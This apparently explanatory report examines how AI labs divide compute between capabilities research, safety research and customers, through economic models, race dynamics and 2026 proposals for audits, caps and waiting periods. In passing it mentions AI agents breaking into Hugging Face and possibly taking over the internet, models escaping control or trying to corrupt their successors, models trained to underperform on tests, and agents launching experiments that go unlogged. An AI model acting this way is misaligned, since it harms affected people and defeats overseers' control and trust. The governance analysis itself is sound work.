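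A company could also keep a compute pledge in full while losing the people who do the research. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024. Under Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, a fall from 30 people to 16 slows research by about 29 percent, and the remaining staff would need more than twice as much compute to make up for it. The real loss may have been larger, since those who left included senior researchers such as OpenAI's cofounder John Schulman.

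The best share probably changes over time. In Gan's model, a schedule that gives safety extra compute early, at the expense of customers, does almost as well as the best rule he tested. A constant share doesn't allow for this timing. Bengio and colleagues want regulations whose requirements tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A company could write a compute pledge the same way, with a low minimum share now and a higher one once its models can do most AI research by themselves. It would also need an outsider to decide when the models had reached that point, because the company would have a reason to decide late.

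## Models of the best split of compute

Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, but they didn't support that fraction with a calculation. Some economists have tried to derive the best split from explicit assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. The percentages they get depend heavily on those assumptions, so the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a percentage.

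### The parts of Gan's model

Gan models a single lab during what he calls a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering (capability C = 0) and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field (C = 1). As in the earlier examples, the lab starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months. If the lab never changes this split, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

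In the symbols used so far, capability grows at the rate

r = a(C) × √(xK),

where x is the share of compute in capabilities research. The square root is the elasticity of 1/2 from the earlier examples. The factor a(C) rises tenfold over the period, because more capable models help more with the research. Compute also grows eightfold, so r is about 28 times as high at the end as at the start, and the second half of the capability gain takes only three of the 18 months.

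Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

q + s = 0.043 + 0.043 × √(y/0.05),

where y is the share of compute in safety research. At a 5 percent share, half of the learning comes with time alone and half comes from research. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. To double the speed of learning, the lab would have to give safety 45 percent of its compute.

The monthly hazard is

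[h(C) + k(C) × r] × e^(−S),

where h(C) is the state risk per month and k(C) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. A year of learning at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard by 64 percent.

If the shares stay the same throughout the period, so do the safety rates s and q, and the ratio s/r falls 28-fold. In his main calculation, Gan therefore assumes that AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research no more productive. This is a very pessimistic assumption about how automation affects the balance between the two.

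A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the total hazard, within two limits. First, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed. This value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so customers who lose 22 percent of their compute lose 11.5 percent of the value. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because the model assumes a rival who is about a year behind.

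### Spending on safety early

The simplest policy takes compute from customers and none from capabilities research, so it doesn't delay any capabilities. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under schedules that reach the limit on lost services, for two assumptions about how dangerous it is to proceed at full speed.

| Schedule | Safety's share of compute | Risk if full speed is 75% dangerous | Risk if full speed is 25% dangerous |
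|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until C = 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, 5% from C = 0.5 | 51.0% | 13.8% |

In the two-stage schedule, the lab devotes a large share of its compute to safety for about 12 months and then returns to 5 percent. By then S is about 1.7 instead of 1.0, so every later hazard is roughly half of what it would have been at full speed. The twelve-stage schedule achieves little more, so a regulator would lose almost nothing by using the two-stage one.

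Using compute for safety early does well because the resulting knowledge keeps protecting the lab, and most of the danger comes late. Customers also lose less, because one percent of the lab's compute is worth much less to them at the start, when the lab has an eighth of its final compute and its models are weaker.

With this limit on lost services, permission to slow capabilities research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

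### Assumed hazards

The policy cuts cumulative hazard by about 49 percent whether the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent. The drops differ in size because Gan assumed a different starting risk in each case. If full speed carried a 5 percent risk, the same schedule would lower it to 2.6 percent.

Gan takes the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. Gan also bases the productivity of safety research on this example, in which strict safety rules cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how fast S must grow to produce it. If such a pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, the best schedule in the table leaves a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. If it would cut the risk to 30 percent, the schedule leaves 43 percent. Nobody has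 measured the effect of such a pause, so neither 50 nor 30 percent is less plausible than 40.

He also assumes that the danger ends when C reaches 1, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control helps to keep its successors safe. The results depend heavily on this assumption. If state risk instead continues from its final level and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the total risk is above 99 percent both at full speed and with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

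### Whether the share or the amount of safety compute matters

The formula for safety learning contains y but not K, so growth in total compute doesn't speed up safety learning, though it does speed up capabilities research in the model. Experiments may need more compute as frontier models grow, but this applies to capabilities research too, so it doesn't justify treating the two differently.

Gan tests the alternative by multiplying the research part of safety learning by √K, where K starts at 1. With this change and constant shares, s almost triples over the period.

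| | Learning depends on the share | Learning depends on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Risk with 14.5% of compute for safety | 58.1% | 35.2% |
| Resulting cut in cumulative hazard | 37% | 52% |

Extra safety compute therefore does more good if the amount matters, and Gan's main results probably undervalue it.

The case for spending early is weaker, though, if the amount of safety compute matters and not only its share. If only the share matters, growth in compute makes each percentage point more valuable to customers every month but no more valuable to safety researchers. This alone lowers the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute by at least 10 percent a month. If the amount matters, a percentage point becomes more valuable to both groups at about the same pace, so that effect disappears. Spending early still has some advantage, because early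 knowledge protects for longer and better models make later compute more valuable to customers.

### Who should give up compute

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research also delays later capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before they arrive. At Gan's best constant split, each percentage point taken from capabilities research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months and removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

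This delay hurts customers too, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for more compute, since capabilities research uses half of the lab's chips until it ends at C = 1. If customers can then use all of those chips, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so a delay postpones a large benefit. The delay hurts them much less if they can't use any of the freed chips.

| For each percentage point moved to safety | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research, if customers can use all the freed chips | Taken from capabilities research, if they can use none |
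|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost (Gan's index) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the period ends, the lab loses less by taking extra safety compute from them than from capabilities research. Below that share, some of the extra compute should come from capabilities research.

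This threshold differs from the 64 percent that Gan compares with Anthropic's accounts, which applies to the share of compute now used for capabilities research. The 64 percent threshold exists because taking a percentage point of compute from capabilities research causes less delay when its share is larger.

The 63.5 percent threshold also rises with the limit on the share of services that customers may lose. As they give up more compute, each further percentage point hurts them more. Once the limit exceeds about 30 percent of services, capabilities research should lose compute in every case. At a limit of 69 percent, a policy that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the regulator can also slow capabilities research, mostly at the start, the risk falls to 21 percent, or to 14.5 percent if customers can't use the freed chips.

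Another important assumption is that the value of services rises with the square root of compute. If it rises only with the fourth root, taking chips from customers hurts them more, and the threshold goes far above 100 percent, so the compute should always come from capabilities research. Evidence Gan cites suggests that, in the short run, a 1 percent cut in the price of AI output raises its use by only slightly more than 1 percent. If prices measure what the last unit is worth to customers, that value falls very quickly as they get more. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, but the available evidence favours taking the compute from capabilities research.

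A real lab might also continue its capabilities research after C = 1 and keep the chips. Customers would then stay well below the threshold, which again favours taking compute from capabilities research.

Slowing capabilities research would stop helping if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, because the longer exposure to state risk would outweigh what the lab learned in the extra time.

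### Spillovers and rules chosen in advance

A regulator may have to set the split before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan therefore considers 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive, or knowledge gained from early AI models protects less well against later ones. The regulator chooses one constant split for all 13 versions, and Gan compares it with the best constant split for each.

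In the ten versions without spillovers, choosing the split before knowing how well safety research will work adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the main limit on services. The increase is small because the best split within that limit is nearly the same whether the research works well or badly.

In the other three versions, a unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capabilities compute would. The extra risk from choosing in advance then rises to as much as 5.9 points. This is mainly because the spillover makes the period end sooner, which benefits customers, so a regulator who knew about it could have moved much more compute to safety within the same limit. With an unchanged split, the spillover raises the risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

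This result depends on treating the end of the period as good. If AI remains dangerous after C = 1, reaching that point sooner is one of the drawbacks of a spillover.

### Models in which safety spending rises over time

Economists who study longer periods often reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model divides scientists between increasing consumption and making technology safer. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), as Gan describes it, divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives.

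In both models, as in Aschenbrenner's later work with Trammell, giving up some consumption hurts richer people less, and they have more to lose by dying. If the value of consumption is logarithmic, losing $1,000 a year hurts someone who consumes $100,000 about a tenth as much as someone who consumes $10,000. So if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, a growing economy moves more of its research to safety over time.

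Aschenbrenner concluded that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. He also warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much safety is worth to people today. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, this amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP annually. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

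One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while Anthropic spends about $1.6 billion a year on safety compute at the rate estimated above for the third quarter of 2026. But the value of avoiding a risk is only an upper limit on what to spend. If $300 billion reduced the risk no more than $10 billion would, the other $290 billion would be wasted. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a country can give up such sums, but not that safety researchers could use them well.

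The growth models and Gan's model disagree less than they seem to. Gan's regulator treats a unit of lost services as equally bad at every date, even though customers receive far more services later. If the value of a unit of services fell as fast as the value of a unit of consumption does in the growth models, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to spend early. The danger in Gan's model also ends after 18 months, so knowledge gained late has little left to protect against, while the growth models cover decades or centuries. A society could therefore spend more on safety as it gets richer and still concentrate its spending near the start of a dangerous period.

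### Which work to do first

The models above treat all safety work as alike. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looks at which work is worth doing early.

One reason to wait is that people can't see clearly what a distant problem will look like, so early research on its details may turn out to be irrelevant. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Other work is more valuable early. A field's direction is easier to change before many people have committed to one, and the gains from improving researchers' skills or recruiting others last for the rest of the effort. Serial research of the kind Soares describes also has to start early. Ord concluded that people should do more of this preparatory work in the following decade and more direct research on particular risks later.

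Gan's case for early spending is weaker if knowledge gained from early systems protects less well against later ones, a problem called nearsightedness. In his main model, knowledge from the first systems protects fully against the last ones. In one of the 13 versions, that protection halves by the end of the period. The risk at full speed in that version is 87 percent instead of 75 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 77 percent.

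Safety research may also become more productive as the systems it studies become more like the dangerous ones. In Gan's main model, raising safety's share relative to customers' share could be best only if safety research's productivity more than tripled during the period. Even then, it might not be best, since knowledge gained late has less time to be useful. But a threefold gain doesn't seem extreme, given that he assumes a tenfold gain for capabilities research. The case for early spending is probably strongest for the work on Ord's list, such as training people and building research tools, and weakest for experiments whose results apply only to current models.

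### Why a developer chooses less safety than a planner

Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world (a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* recommends his criticism). Gan's regulator likewise decides for a single lab. In reality, several developers decide separately, and each has reasons to move faster than they would collectively choose.

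Much of the work on this problem builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Because care slows a team down, a team with a large lead can be careful and still win, but teams that are close together can win by being slightly less careful than their rivals. More teams therefore tend to mean more danger. Better information about rivals can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, describes later work that found the opposite in most cases. In that work, revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

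In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much the two decisions could differ. In the model, three labs each keep 5 percent of their compute for safety and choose how much to use for capabilities research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Half of the industry's value is a prize for the commercial leader, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

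If the labs agree to delay by one month, they lose 0.25 percent of their future value because profits arrive later, so they accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard, because it causes only a third of the total. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would lower hazard by at least 0.0075. Slowing down alone also makes the lab less likely to win the prize, which raises the requirement to 0.083, or 33 times what the labs would require together.

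| | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan set the strength of the competition so that the racing labs would choose 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that choice if the labs already believed in a 75 percent risk. It doesn't show that competition explains how fast real labs go. If the labs believe in a 25 percent risk, the requirement for a delay is 7 times the joint one instead of 33 times, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. The common rule also earns the labs the most. A government that counted harm to everyone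 else would have a further reason to slow the labs down, although it would also count what people lose by getting better AI later.

Labs in this model can't change their safety share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that choose directly between speed and safety. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety. Gan finds a similar effect when he adds labs. Two racing labs use 11 percent of their compute for capabilities research, while four or five labs use all of it except the 5 percent fixed for safety.

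Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example with two firms, the firm that builds AGI gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 10 if there is one, and the chance of a catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner can expect to lose 2, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of them is going to build it anyway, the other expects to lose 6 by staying out and only 4 by joining the race with an even chance of winning. Wioletta Dziuda, a coauthor, gives this reason for racing in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school. The article adds that firms might support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would also restrain their rivals.

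According to the same article, a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model of a race, the rivals slow down only partly. If one of the three labs cuts its capabilities research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would achieve.

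*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that, to gain an advantage, competing firms may release AI too early, but they may also delay release to learn from a rival's experience. Releasing too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. This case seems more relevant to frontier labs, which build similar models and release them within weeks of each other.

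*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested racing behaviour with human participants. Their position in the race and their opponents' behaviour influenced how much risk they took, although these patterns come from exploratory analysis. The results support the idea that pressure from rivals makes people less careful. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when most of the harm would fall on others.

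### When cheaper safety makes developers go faster

A better safety method makes each level of capability less dangerous. It can also make a racing developer less willing to wait, because a further month of delay then removes less danger. In Gan's model of a race, when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the labs raise the share of compute for capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, but it would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had kept their old speed. When productivity improves more, the labs lose up to about a third of the safety gain this way.

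The labs also go faster when safety research is less productive. If its productivity falls by a quarter, waiting achieves so little that the labs use 95 percent of their compute for capabilities research, and the risk rises to 89 percent. Labs in this model are therefore most willing to wait when safety research works well enough to make waiting worthwhile but still leaves plenty of risk to remove.

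A rule that requires more safety compute can have a similar effect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the labs put the remaining 75 percent into capabilities research and leave no compute for serving customers. The risk still falls to 54 percent. The model leaves out customer revenue, which labs need in order to pay for their chips, so it probably exaggerates how much real labs would speed up.

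Jensen and colleagues ask a related question about the price of compute. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

A × (safety compute)^α ÷ P^θ,

where P is performance, which grows with performance compute raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose α and β are both 1/2, the odds of safety are 4 to 1, and cheaper chips let a developer double both kinds of compute. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1. With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but didn't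 prove it in general. Nobody knows θ for frontier AI, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to make chips cheaper or more expensive.

Making compute cheaper for just one developer has less obvious effects. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute to make disaster very unlikely. A small subsidy may do harm, even if it goes to the more careful developer, because its rivals may put less effort into safety to keep up. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful developer works best when its rival thinks safety is very easy, because that rival would spend little of any subsidy it received on safety.

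## Auditing the split and setting limits on it

In Gan's model of a race, one rule for all labs reduces risk far more than one lab slowing down alone. But outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept its Superalignment pledge, and without reliable records of how each lab uses its chips, they couldn't check whether labs followed a shared rule either. In 2026 several groups proposed ways to keep such records, as well as limits that could rely on them. Supporters call this "pacing the frontier", but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what that would mean in practice.

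### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. A company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen describe four steps.

The company first logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without that last item, an agent could launch experiments that nobody connects to the original job. When the company runs a finished model, the log also records whether the output later goes into training.

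Next, the company converts time on its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into capabilities and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute is idle. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and the auditor verifies them.

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative split, capabilities research gets 64 percent of the compute, safeguards get 4 percent, and other research, such as safety work, gets another 4 percent. Customers get 19 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The last 2 percent serves customers but also produces data that the company trains on, so it counts towards capabilities and brings the capabilities total to 66 percent.

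Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute used by such projects were in the wrong category, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent were, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from a short description.

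Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks published under California law and later in their financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves.

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor must verify that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no others. The second check requires an inventory of all the company's chips, which seems feasible for large labs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify now or soon.

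Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more to gain by misreporting. Executives could lie, staff could hide work from their own leaders, or people could settle every doubtful case in the company's favour without quite meaning to deceive. Dean and Larsen estimate that with stronger auditing, the error would be about 6 percent even with this greater incentive to misreport.

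That is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from a real audit. If it means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reports 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent. With an elasticity of 1/2, its research would be about 18 percent faster than the report implied. Safety research gets 4 percent of compute in the example, so the possible error is larger than its entire share. Such audits would therefore be better at confirming a large cut in capabilities research than a small increase in safety research.

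### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's rule counts any work that benefits capabilities as capabilities research, even if it is safety work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to turn this rule into a usable definition. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that slows AI progress when a regulator limits the activities it covers, that companies can't escape by describing their work differently, and that reasonable experts would apply the same way.

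The simplest definition that meets these requirements counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield add exceptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders keep access to the models. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for the definition to identify which activities really speed up AI, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that helps capabilities. They largely ignore activities that use little compute.

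The strict rule is a sensible way to prevent evasion, but it can discourage valuable safety work. Suppose a lab is at its limit and wants to use 2 percent of its compute on a method that makes models much more honest and slightly more useful. It would first have to cancel 2 percentage points of ordinary capabilities research. It would not have to cancel any for a less valuable safety project with no spillover. The rule therefore pushes labs towards safety work without spillovers, even where, as Christiano argues, work with a small spillover would achieve more.

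Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exception for narrow safety work if the definition proves too hard to apply. All safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute and could end up worse off than with no rule.

### Minimum shares and published safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed limiting capabilities research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. The company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

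The proposal tries to avoid having to define safety research, because regulators know less than the company about what its research is for, and most projects probably mix safety and capabilities. Auditors would check that the company published the results and, with some exceptions, the code, rather than judge whether each project was about safety. If a company used this compute to find a better training method, it would pay for the discovery and have to share it with all its competitors.

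Publication weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. A company that must use a quarter of its chips this way gives up more profitable uses for them, so it might still prefer published research that improves its products to research that only makes them safer, particularly if its rivals would take a while to copy the results.

Publication can also make the safety research worse. A company won't want to run experiments with its newest code and methods if it has to reveal them, so researchers may have to study older systems. The August proposal would therefore allow exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an auditor for more exceptions, but the auditor would make sure that the company published any progress in capabilities.

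The AI Futures Project isn't sure of the best arrangement and suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. If that produced useful safety research, the government could raise the minimum to 25 percent. The project also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors would judge what counts as safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capabilities discoveries. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would require the difficult judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

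### A cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's November proposal limits capabilities research directly and lets the company decide what to do with the rest of its compute. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve AI so fast that capabilities rise very steeply. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control from people, and that governments should therefore use it to arrange something more lasting. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

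A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting capabilities research from the illustrative 66 percent of compute to 15 percent divides its compute by 4.4. If the lab's total compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, then capabilities research under the cap always has as much compute as it would have had about 13 months earlier without the cap. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but this calculation shows why a cap on the share delays capabilities research without stopping its growth.

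A constant cap also gains most of its time at relatively low levels of capability, as the August proposal acknowledges. The proposal favors having that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A government could tighten the cap as capabilities rise, but it would need to measure them well. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, so auditors would have to check for this.

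A conditional rule could avoid slowing research that isn't yet dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes thresholds for the risks from automated AI research. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff into serving users or making automated research safer. This approach relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

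### More safety research or slower capabilities research

Both kinds of rule raise the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, but they combine two ways of doing so in different proportions. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, calls the ability to develop new capabilities safely "safety progress" and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary "capability restraint".

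The table applies both to Dean and Larsen's example lab, which starts with 66 percent of its compute helping capabilities and 4 percent in safety research. It assumes an elasticity of 1/2 for both. The shares in the third row come from their example of a lab after reallocation, which has a looser limit than the 15 percent cap. The last row uses the August minimums and the AI Futures Project's assumption that the safety work would help capabilities as much as a further 5 percent of compute.

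| Change | Safety research speed | Capabilities research speed | Ratio compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 4% to 11%, capabilities unchanged | +66% | no change | 1.7 times |
| Capabilities 66% to 20%, safety unchanged | no change | −45% | 1.8 times |
| Both changes | +66% | −45% | 3.0 times |
| August minimums (25% safety, 5% capabilities) | +150% | −61% | 6.4 times |

The first two rows give almost the same ratio but have different consequences. More safety research alone doesn't delay dangerous systems, whereas slowing capabilities research makes the same progress take about 1.8 times as long. This also gives more time for legislation, experience with existing models and serial research, but people are exposed for longer to the risks of the systems already in use and wait longer for better ones.

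The first change also takes 7 percentage points of compute from other uses, while the second frees 46. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get most of the freed compute, raising their share from 19 to 51 percent. A company under a cap could therefore sell more use of its existing models while improving them more slowly. The last row is probably too optimistic about safety, because it ignores the cost of publication and assumes that a lab could make good use of more than six times as much safety compute.

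### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

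Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models show many of the problems that matter, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's plan to pause late rests on the same idea.

He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

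*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow frontier AI development more generally. To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

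Anthropic took several steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

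The AI Futures Project saw less value in the training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can set a company back a lot against its competitors while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the next model starts later but from a better design. Lifland calls such a build-up of unused improvements a software overhang.

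Lifland's estimates for waiting periods are longer:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from the same group's model and are very uncertain. They suggest that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would matter more than the six-week delay, because the wait would slow each generation of models.

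Waiting periods could also replace compute caps. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers restricting how companies use new models internally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two to be best. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has a larger effect once AI does most of the research.

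Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Suppose it had 150 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers before the move. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, moving 100 people makes safety research 32 percent faster and capabilities research 6 percent slower, which raises the ratio of safety speed to capabilities speed by about 41 percent. The starting numbers are invented, and people need time to learn a new field, but the move may still do more for the balance than the six-week delay that got most of the attention.

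### Limits based on evidence of safety

Amodei's plan to block models above certain thresholds depends on judging whether those models are safe enough. In one version, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if it can't.

The August proposal treated a limit on risk as the ideal in principle, for example 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. That is still an enormous risk, since three companies at the limit for 18 months would create a total chance of catastrophe of about 42 percent. But such a rule would reward a lab for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. It would also let auditors who caught a model trying to corrupt its successor demand that the lab withdraw the model, whereas a compute cap would let the lab keep using it within its allowance.

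By November, people at the AI Futures Project were arguing against starting with this approach. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and might approve dangerous models. Westover compares waiting until the danger is close with braking just before a cliff, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects.

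The objection is convincing for now, but it also implies a limit on what a cap can achieve. A cap gives people more time to work out how to judge safety, but somebody still has to make that judgement before a lab builds the dangerous system.

### Limits based on training loss

Regulators could also limit how capable models get instead of how much compute goes into them. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed using pretraining loss for this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss on new text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

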